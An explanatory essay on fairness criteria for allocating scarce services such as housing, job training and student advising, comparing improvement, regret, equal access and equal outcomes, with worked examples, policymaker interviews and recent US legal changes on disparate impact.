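With equal places, single adults do better on improvement, because they gain 20 points on average and families gain 5. Families do better on regret, because they fall 5 points short of their best service and single adults fall 20 points short. Kallus and Zhou's true positive rate would show no gap. If transitional housing never does worse than a shelter, 40 of the single adults and 10 of the families are responders, and half of the responders in each group get a place.

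The conflict follows from a simple identity. For any household,

improvement + regret = utility of best service − utility of worst service.

The right-hand side does not depend on what the agency does. Its average here is 40 points for single adults and 10 for families, so if the agency makes the improvements equal, the regrets must differ by 30 points. More generally, Mashiat and colleagues prove in their first theorem that an allocation can meet both criteria only if the average distance between best and worst service is the same in every group. The result resembles the impossibility theorems for classifiers, with this distance in place of the base rate.

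Their second theorem shows that the two criteria can favor opposite groups if the distances differ and, for each group, some feasible rule favors it on improvement. In the proof, the agency applies one such rule to a random part of the population, with a matching share of the places, and applies a rule favoring the other group to everyone else. By varying the sizes of the two parts, it can produce any gap in improvement between those of the original rules, including a small one in favor of the group with more to gain. The identity then implies that regret favors the other group. In the example, the criteria favor opposite groups whenever single adults get more than 20 but fewer than 80 places.

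Mashiat and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice, using the predictions from Kube, Das and Fowler for 3,375 households that needed a bed and were ineligible for prevention. The best and worst services differed by an average of 7 points for households without children and 4 points for those with children. Caseworkers' actual assignments favored households without children by 1.3 points on improvement and households with children by 1.6 points on regret. They also favored black men over white men by 2 points on improvement, but white men by 0.9 points on regret. These gaps are small, and the weaknesses of the original estimates also affect them.

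An agency also has to decide whether to measure improvement as a difference or a ratio. Suppose that one household's chance of a good outcome rises from 20% to 40% and another's from 50% to 75%. The second household gains more percentage points (25 versus 20), but the first has the larger ratio (2 versus 1.5). Mashiat and colleagues define versions of both criteria that use ratios, and in their simulations, switching from differences to ratios could reverse which group was favored.

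In another simulation, two groups gained the same on average from each service, but the gains varied more within one group. An allocation that maximized total utility gave 65% of that group their best service, compared with 46% of the other group. Maximizing total utility favors people with unusually large gains, and the more varied group had more of them.

Neither criterion accounts for how badly off a group is. In the example, equal improvement gives 80 places to families, who need them less and gain less from them, and leaves single adults with a 48% chance of staying out of homelessness. Equal regret gives everyone a 72% chance, but only because both groups have the same chance after their best service. If transitional housing could raise single adults' chance to only 60%, equal regret would leave them well behind families.

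### Equal help or equal results

An agency can make equal outcomes across groups its fairness criterion. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compares this criterion with equal access to help, using Los Angeles as its main case. In 2022, Los Angeles County had more than 69,000 homeless people and about 30,000 permanent housing units. People who want housing answer a survey that scores their vulnerability from 0 to 17. A case manager then enrolls them in a program, and some eventually receive housing.

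Jo and colleagues define fairness separately for each stage:

- **Enrollment:** the same share of each group enrolls in each program. A stricter agency can require this among people with the same vulnerability score.
- **Allocation:** the same share of each group receives each kind of housing. People whom a case manager recommends for one program should also be equally likely, in every group, to end up with something else.
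- **Outcomes:** the same share of each group ends up with a good result, such as not returning to homelessness.

Equal rates at one stage do not guarantee equal rates at a later one. Caseworkers have described black clients who enrolled in a program but received nothing because no landlord would accept them. A 2018 committee of the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which runs the system, found that black people received housing at the same rate as white people but returned to homelessness more often than any other group.

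Equal shares of help usually do not lead to equal outcomes. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B would stay housed without help, and that the agency serves the same share of each. According to Jo and colleagues, the outcomes are equal only if

(average benefit in B − average benefit in A) × share served = 60% − 40%.

If help adds 30 points in group A and 40 in group B, serving everyone closes only half of the 20-point gap. If it adds 10 points in group A and 50 in group B, the outcomes match only when the agency serves exactly half of each group. The formula assumes that the people served in each group gain, on average, as much as the whole group would. An agency that picks recipients by benefit can close more of the gap, but not necessarily all of it.

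The next example, also invented, has 400 people in each group and 400 places.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people (70% stay housed without help, 80% with it) | 300 | 100 |
| High-risk people (30% stay housed without help, 60% with it) | 100 | 300 |
| **Number who stay housed if:** | | |
| Nobody gets help | 240 | 160 |
| Each group gets 200 places, high-risk people first | 280 | 220 |
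| All 400 places go to high-risk people | 270 | 250 |
| Group A gets 50 places and group B gets 350, high-risk people first | 255 | 255 |

Equal shares leave a gap of 60 people. Giving every place to high-risk people, whatever their group, reduces the gap to 20 and keeps the most people housed. No rule that treats people with the same risk and benefit alike can reduce the gap further, because this rule already serves all the high-risk people and no one else.

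The last rule closes the gap by using group membership. Under it, the agency turns away 50 high-risk people in group A and serves 50 low-risk people in group B, who gain a third as much, so ten fewer people stay housed in total. The 50 people in group A could fairly object that the agency passed them over for people who needed a place less and would gain less from it.

Jo and colleagues also prove how the smallest achievable gap depends on what the agency knows, assuming that help does not harm any kind of person on average. A rule based on baseline risk alone will usually leave unequal outcomes, even if the risk score is perfectly calibrated, because people with the same score can gain different amounts. Adding expected benefit, or other features such as age or past addresses, never widens the smallest achievable gap and sometimes narrows it. A rule that uses risk, benefit and group membership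 can do at least as well as one that uses every feature except group membership. Such a rule can close the gap completely if serving everyone in the worse-off groups would raise their outcomes to the level that the best-off group reaches without help.

An agency can always ignore extra information, so having more cannot worsen the best available rule for closing the gap. But these results do not show that an agency will use the information to close the gap. In the earlier example of 60 training places, ranking by benefit gave more jobs to the group that was already better off. Once a rule accounts for both risk and benefit, other features can narrow the gap only by indicating group membership. Jo and colleagues note that rules usually prohibit the direct use of group membership. An agency that may not use race could still get part of the same effect by using a person's neighborhood, which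 raises similar legal and moral questions.

He, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments*, show that that prohibition can worsen outcomes. They looked for the rule with the best average outcome under a limit on the outcome gap between groups. When the limit was tight, a rule that could treat similar people from different groups differently did much better on simulated data than one that could not. In an application to American school funding, they found that test scores responded more to funding in counties with many black families, so a rule that sent those counties more money could raise scores while treating the counties more fairly.

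### Strict rankings when places are scarce

Most agencies use a simpler method than any of these criteria, ranking people by priority and working down the list. One large American county, described in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026), sorts people into queues by predicted risk of homelessness and offers housing within each queue in order of arrival.

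*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) studies how priority lists affect groups that the lists don't mention. It compares a strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, with a weighted scheme that reserves a fixed share of places for each category. The paper assumes that the agency doesn't discriminate within a category, so any gap between groups comes from how the groups are spread across categories.

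One example uses shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024, with families ranked above single adults. Refugees were more likely than other people to be in families, so the ranking favored them even though it didn't use refugee status. If the city could house 5% of its shelter population, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other people would get a place. An official might ignore this gap of about one percentage point, but a person waiting for housing might notice that refugees had a 26% better chance. A weighted scheme that reserved 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults reduced the relative gap to 13%.

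Moon and Guha prove that under a strict ranking the relative gap can become extremely large as places run out. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get help, the first group is 40 times as likely to get it. Adding one percentage point to both rates cuts the ratio to about 20, while the absolute gap stays at 39 points. The shelter example is much milder, because its relative gap stays constant while all the places go to families. Moon and Guha did not ask people in shelters which gap they notice, and they chose the weights arbitrarily.

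Their analysis covers who gets a place but not how much the place helps them. If families gained much more from housing than single adults, the strict ranking could be justified despite its larger gap. If families gained less, there would be little reason to choose either scheme.

### What the public and officials want

These criteria often conflict, so it matters what people think the services are for. In *Just Resource Allocation?*, Kube, Das and colleagues (2022) gave participants pairs of homeless households and asked which one in each pair should get transitional housing. One household was more vulnerable, and the other would benefit more from the housing. Of the 179 people who received no instructions about the goal, 94 mostly chose the household that would benefit more, 67 mostly chose the more vulnerable one, and 18 were too inconsistent to classify.

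The way the researchers presented the choice also mattered. About a third of participants favored vulnerable households at first but switched after seeing an algorithm's predictions of outcomes in a different context. In another task, predictions reinforced existing views, leading people who favored the vulnerable to choose them even more often and people who favored benefit to choose them less. An agency that gives its staff predicted outcomes may therefore change their priorities as well as inform them. Kube and colleagues recruited the participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were not experts.

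Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, interviewed 13 people who influence housing policy in Los Angeles. The interviewer showed them two allocation rules that a computer had learned from the county's records. Each would have helped about 300 more clients leave homelessness than the historical policy. One equalized the rate at which racial groups received permanent supportive housing, and the other the rate at which they left homelessness.

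The policymakers liked the gains but disagreed on which kind of equality to pursue. One preferred equal access because the county might have given little help to Latino and Asian people in the past, and a rule based on its records could give them too little help again. Another pointed out that not everyone needs permanent supportive housing, so equal access to it is a doubtful goal. Nearly all were open to using such a tool if a person still made the final decision.

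They might also have disagreed about the outcome. The interview slides in the extended version of *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* list several possible goals, including getting the most people off the street, helping those most likely to die there, and reducing emergency room visits and jail time. Each goal could favor different clients. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2021) argues that designers should learn from political philosophers who study how societies have set such priorities for goods like housing and donated organs.

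Measuring benefits instead of errors changes the trade-offs between groups but doesn't remove them. Error-rate parity conflicts with calibration when groups have different base rates. Improvement conflicts with regret when the services can do more for one group than for another, and equal help conflicts with equal outcomes when one group would do worse without help. An agency can't tell what it would give up by choosing a criterion until it knows how large these differences are, and learning that requires following people after they move into housing. One policymaker told Johnston and colleagues that Los Angeles has little data on whether a placement turned out well, because the system tends to record a client as housed without following up.

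## Which criterion fits which decision

Error-rate parity and welfare-based fairness sometimes have the same requirements, and *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) works out when. The paper uses four numbers, written w_dy, for the value of a decision to the person it affects, where d is the decision (1 for a loan, 0 for a refusal) and y is the outcome (1 if the applicant would repay, 0 if not). For example, w_10 is the value of a loan to someone who defaults. The designer also has to decide who has a claim to the benefit (for example, everyone or only people who would repay) and whether to aim for equality or something else, such as the best result for the worst-off group. Each familiar parity criterion corresponds to one set of these choices, always with equality as the aim.

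### When equal rates mean equal benefit

Statistical parity amounts to equal average benefit across groups if everyone has the same claim and a loan is worth the same to every borrower, whether or not the borrower repays. If a loan is worth u and a refusal is worth v, a group's average is

v + (u − v) × share of the group that gets a loan,

so two groups have the same average exactly when the bank lends to the same share of each.

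Equal opportunity amounts to equal average benefit among people who would repay, if a loan makes the same difference to a good payer in every group. The average for good payers is

w_01 + (w_11 − w_01) × true positive rate.

This formula does not include people who would default. Under the same condition, equal false positive rates mean equal average benefit among those people, and equalized odds requires equal average benefit among good payers and among defaulters separately.

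Both results depend on people with the same label gaining the same amount, and often they don't. Suppose the bank satisfies statistical parity by lending to 50 of 100 applicants in each group, and 45 borrowers repay in group A but only 30 in group B. With the credit-score changes from the lending section (75 points up for a repaid loan, 150 down for a default), group A gains 2,625 points in total and group B loses 750.

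Baumann and colleagues give a medical example. A new cancer drug cures everyone who takes it, but some patients suffer severe side effects. Over a year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life, a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8, and a treated patient without them loses nothing. The drug therefore helps on average only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and the hospital treats exactly the patients above that threshold. Because the drug's trials included too few minority patients, they have side effects more often, and the hospital treats a smaller share of them. To reach statistical parity by treating more minority patients, it would have to choose people whom the drug hurts on average, such as a patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects, who loses an average of 0.56 years with the drug and 0.4 without it.

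Equal opportunity fails in a similar way. Suppose each group has 50 good payers and the bank lends to 40 in each. Good payers in group A can easily borrow elsewhere, so a loan saves them only $500. Good payers in group B would otherwise use a payday lender, so a loan saves them $2,000. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, but the ten refusals in each group cost group A's good payers $5,000 in total and group B's $20,000.

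The failure can be larger when the label is need for an intervention. The welders and carers in the opening section need the course equally often, but it helps the welders far more, so reaching the same share of those in need in each group doesn't benefit the groups equally. Using responders as the label fixes this problem, since every responder gains exactly one job. Equal true positive rates then mean equal benefit among responders, if a job is worth the same to each of them.

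A designer could drop parity and require equal average benefit directly, but this can also hurt people. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that the best trade-off between a decision-maker's own utility and such a measure requires a separate cutoff for each group, usually accepting people above it but sometimes those below it. In one simulation, the decision-maker's own interest was to accept anyone with more than a 33% chance of success, but acceptance helped people on average only above 50%. To narrow the gap in benefit between the groups, the best rule raised the worse-off group's cutoff to 42%, which kept out people whom acceptance would have hurt on average, and accepted everyone in the better-off group, including those it would hurt. To narrow the gap further, the rule began rejecting the better-off group's most promising members. Maximin gives no credit for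 making the better-off group worse off, which is one reason Baumann and colleagues want designers to consider aims other than equality.

Theories of justice usually concern what individuals should get, whereas parity criteria compare groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, argue that no real system gives everyone exactly what justice requires, and that group criteria test whether one group bears most of the shortfalls. An employment office that wants to give every responder a place will miss some of them, and equal opportunity tests whether it misses them at the same rate in each group. The office still needs a view about what each person should get, which a parity criterion can't supply.

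### Arguments for parity when help is scarce

Kallus and Zhou suggest a moral basis for equal opportunity in programs that help people. Adler holds that a person has a claim to a place in such a program if they would be better off with one. Every responder would gain a job, so responders in different groups seem to have equal claims and should have equal chances of getting a place.

In the two-group example with 60 places, moving from the benefit ranking to equal true positive rates takes places from eight responders in group A and gives places to two in group B, which is hard to justify if all ten have equal claims. A defender of parity can answer that chances matter more than totals, and that under the benefit ranking a responder in group B had only half the chance of one in group A. But parity equalizes only the group averages. Responders in group A each have a 60% chance of a place, while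 those in group B have a 100% or 20% chance, depending on the kind of client. To give all responders the same chance, the office would have to hold a lottery among all 200 clients, which would produce 12 jobs instead of the 30 under the benefit ranking.

A stronger argument is that the estimates of benefit may reflect discrimination. Kallus and Zhou imagine that job counseling does less for one racial group than for another. One explanation is that employers discriminate, so a better job search gets members of the group fewer offers. Another is that more of them want jobs they lack the skills for, which help with searching doesn't address. Kallus and Zhou think the first case remains a fairness problem, while the second may not be. Telling them apart takes a lot of information, and researchers may disagree about the causes.

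Suppose 100 places create ten jobs in group A but only four in group B because employers discriminate against group B. The benefit ranking gives the places to group A, so members of group B lose a place because employers already treat them badly. A welfarist can partly answer this by pointing out that giving group B the places wouldn't stop the discrimination, and that the office might help more by sending people to employers who have agreed to hire them. If group B is worse off, a welfarist should also count its members' gains for more, and with a weight above 2.5 they would get the places. But a formula based only on well-being treats a gap caused by discrimination the same as an equally large gap with an innocent cause. Anyone who thinks a government owes something extra to victims of discrimination has to add that as a separate reason.

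Low benefit can have other troubling causes. Kallus and Zhou mention a large multi-country trial of intensive support for extremely poor people, in which the poorest seemed to gain least in lasting income. They accept that an agency might help such people anyway on humanitarian grounds. That argument supports a welfare function closer to maximin and doesn't require parity between groups.

Some people prefer parity because estimates of benefit are noisy and officials can manipulate them. Suppose a course raises the share of younger clients with a job by ten points after six months but by only two after two years, while older clients gain five points at both dates. An official who wants to favor younger clients can choose to measure jobs at six months. An agency can limit this danger by publishing the outcome, the measurement date and the weights before it knows who will get places. Equal opportunity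 among responders has the same problem because it relies on the same estimates. Parity based on simpler labels can be manipulated too, since someone has to choose the label, and the health software that used cost in place of need shows how much that choice matters.

The final argument is that outsiders can audit error rates. Such audits work best when the label doesn't depend on the decision. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) is a vendor's paper about software that helps decide whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. It rejects equal approval rates as a criterion because eligibility and severity of illness can differ between groups for good reasons. Instead, it compares error rates and tests whether the differences, including their margins of error, stay within a tolerance set in advance. Whether a patient meets the insurer's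 guideline doesn't depend on the software's recommendation, so an auditor can check it. The audit can't show whether the guideline itself directs treatment to the people who gain most.

For job training, by contrast, additional jobs are easier to measure than error rates. The formula for responders' true positive rate works only if the course harms nobody, whereas a trial can measure the additional jobs in each group without that assumption. In the earlier example of younger and older clients, the office created five additional jobs per 100 clients in both groups, however many people the course harmed, but even a small amount of possible harm made it impossible to tell which group's responders the office missed more often. Without trial data, an outsider can't estimate the additional jobs or the true positive rates, and can check only the share of each group that got a place. A large gap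 in those shares is a good reason to ask the agency for its evidence on benefit.

### Objections to welfare from rights and desert

The welfare approach has more trouble with decisions that punish or confine people. Suppose a court accepts detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, and detains four defendants who each have a 25% risk. On average, three of the four would have committed no violent crime. In a welfare calculation, the prevented crime outweighs the harm of jailing those three. Many people object that defendants who have not been convicted have a right not to be jailed just because jailing them benefits others more than it harms them.

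Sentencing raises a similar objection based on desert, the idea that punishment should depend on what a person did. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so a court that minimized total harm might give a 20-year-old a longer sentence than a 50-year-old for the same crime. An old objection to utilitarianism is that it could even justify knowingly convicting an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot.

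A welfarist can reply that people would live in fear of a court that jailed low-risk people for the benefit of others, so firm limits make everyone better off in the long run. This is plausible, but it makes a person's protection depend on a prediction about how the public would react. Giving more weight to the harm of wrongful detention also leaves that protection conditional, because a large enough gain to others still outweighs the harm. People who believe in rights want a fixed limit, such as a rule that nobody below a certain level of risk may be jailed before trial, whatever the effect on total welfare.

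Error-rate parity doesn't provide that limit either. A court that wrongly detained half of the harmless defendants in every group would have equal false positive rates. But parity works well alongside a limit. As Penn and Patty put it, balanced error rates express the idea that people who behave the same way should face the same chances, whatever their group. Once the law defines who may be detained, comparing false positive rates is one way to check whether mistakes fall mostly on one group, although applying a single cutoff to everyone can also produce a gap in these rates.

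Lending raises milder versions of these objections. A planner who cared only about borrowers' welfare would refuse an applicant with a 60% chance of repaying, because such loans lower credit scores on average. But the applicant may know more about their own prospects than the planner does, and may reasonably want to take the risk.

The objections are much weaker when an office allocates training places. Few people think anyone deserves a course as a reward, and the clients the office turns down lose nothing they already have. The objections return if the service is compulsory, as in the American program that can require jobless people to attend reemployment services.

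### Features that decide the matter

The arguments so far point to five questions about a decision.

- Does it help the person or burden them? A burden calls for limits that protect each individual, and then for a check on who suffers the mistakes. With help, the main question is how much each person gains.
- Whose objective sets the rule? A bank's cutoff serves the bank, so somebody else has to check how it affects applicants. A public agency can build its clients' well-being into the rule.
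- Does the label exist before the decision? If so, error rates mean what they appear to mean. If the label is an effect of the decision, an auditor can't observe it for any individual.
- Is the number of places fixed? If so, a place for one person is a place that someone else doesn't get, and their gains have to be compared.
- Can anyone estimate the effects? Without a trial or very good records, an agency can't rank people by benefit, and has to use need or a lottery.

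Hertweck and colleagues conclude that the right pattern of distribution depends on the context. In their example, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, but unequal shares can save eight. Resource limits may be open to change, and Kallus and Zhou note that some critics of targeting think arguing for a bigger budget does more good than choosing recipients well.

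The table applies the five questions to six decisions.

| Decision | Help or burden | Whose objective | Label | Fixed places | Can anyone estimate the effects? | What fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Help if the borrower repays, harm if not | The lender's profit | Would repay; mostly exists beforehand | No | Partly, from credit records | One cutoff on accurate scores, with a check on true positive rates and on borrowers' losses |
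| Pretrial detention | Burden | Public safety | Would offend if released; exists beforehand | No | Crimes prevented, roughly | A limit on who may be jailed, then a check on false positive rates |
| Child-welfare screening | Protects children, burdens parents | The child's safety | Danger without an investigation; exists beforehand | Staff time | The danger, yes; the effect of investigating, with difficulty | Error rates against the untreated outcome |
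| Job training | Help | Clients' employment | Would find work only with the course; an effect | Yes | Yes, with a trial | Expected benefit, with stated weights |
| Housing | Help | Clients' stability | Would stay housed only with the service; an effect | Yes, very few | Partly, from records | Expected benefit, with stated weights and a check on each group's outcomes |
| Care management | Help | Patients' health and the health system's costs | Need exists beforehand; benefit is an effect | Yes | Yes, with a trial | Health need at first, then expected benefit once a trial has measured it |

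Some of these entries are debatable. A lender that serves people with no other source of credit is closer to a public program, so its effect on borrowers should matter more. Child-welfare screening would belong in a different row if the agency offered something different. Kallus and Zhou cite critics who would use the same risk predictions to give families childcare instead of treating them with suspicion. An agency that did so would be giving help, and should ask which families would gain most.

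A program meant to help people can also make decisions that burden them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud, which singled out low-income and minority families and led to false accusations that ruined some of them financially. Deciding who gets a childcare benefit is a question of welfare, but deciding whom to accuse of fraud is much closer to a criminal case. A family that did nothing wrong has a claim not to be accused, however much money the program recovers.

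### A student early-warning system

Colleges use early-warning systems to predict which students will not finish, so that advisors can contact them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what a college can do about unfairness when a vendor controls the model and the college can adjust only its outputs. With 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, the researchers built their own version of the model, treated it as closed, and tried six published methods for making its outputs fairer.

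In this study, a positive result is a prediction that the student will succeed, so a false positive is a struggling student whom nobody contacts. A false negative is a student who would have finished anyway but takes up an advisor's time. One method was designed to equalize true positive rates between women and men. The table gives the results for students whose data the researchers set aside for testing.

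| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful students wrongly flagged | 3% | 0.2% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Struggling students missed | 56% | 84% | 41% | 73% |
| All students flagged | 12% | 4% | 23% | 9% |

The method nearly closed the gap by flagging far fewer students, which left most struggling students of both sexes without help. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre because the college's figures would look better while its students were worse off.

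Another method gave each group the same rate of positive predictions, about 50%. It caught many more struggling students, missing only about 12% of the women and men who went on to fail or leave, but it flagged half the student body. With 3,000 new students and 15 advisors, each advisor would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The advisors could realistically handle between 8% and 25% of students, so the college couldn't use this kind of parity.

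Two methods went wrong because they assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. International students were fewer than domestic students, so one method changed 706 predictions for international students to success. The share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%, while the share for domestic students stayed at 44%. McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged, because the model predicted success for more of them. That is true if being flagged as at risk is a stigma. But if a flag is an offer of help, international students were already worse served, and the correction took more help away from them. A college can't tell which group a method favors until it decides whether a flag is mainly a burden or mainly help.

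The researchers say the exact rates apply only to their copy of the model. The larger limitation is that the study measures errors in predicting who will finish, whereas the college wants to know whom advising would help. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that a high chance of dropping out is a poor guide to needing help, and that there is little evidence that the help these systems trigger keeps students enrolled. The college also labels students who transfer as failures, and its records don't show which past students received help.

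This case is therefore mixed, because the college is giving help under a fixed capacity, which favors expected benefit as the criterion, but has only a prediction of risk. It could estimate the benefit without the vendor's cooperation by offering advising to randomly selected students at each risk level and tracking who stays enrolled. In the financial-aid experiment in the opening section, the students at highest risk were the wrong ones to prompt, and the same might be true of advising. Until it has that evidence, the college could set the number of flags to what its advisors can handle and compare how many struggling students it misses in each group.

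### Group-specific cutoffs and the law

Narrowing such a gap may require a different cutoff for each group, and whether that is legal depends on the country. According to McConvey and colleagues, Canadian human rights rules let institutions use demographic data to promote equity and are mainly concerned with discriminatory outcomes. American law is stricter and has recently become more so. Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on hiring tests. Under federal guidelines on disparate impact, an employer could also be liable for unequal hiring results whatever its intent. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that these guidelines were unconstitutional because they pushed employers to discriminate by race. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion doesn't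 change the statute or end private and state claims. In lending, a rule that took effect on July 21 rejects disparate-impact claims under the main federal credit discrimination law and practically ends for-profit lenders' special credit programs, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, which says a lawsuit seeks to overturn the rule. The federal education and health departments have also dropped disparate impact as a test of discrimination, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) and KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) report. American institutions therefore face less federal pressure to narrow gaps and more legal risk if they do it with group-specific cutoffs. But it isn't always clear what counts as using such cutoffs. Wilms and Heitz used census data to examine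 an algorithm that traded accuracy against equal rates of positive decisions. They found that it had in effect applied a different cutoff to each group without seeing which group anyone belonged to. They leave open whether the law should treat that as discrimination.
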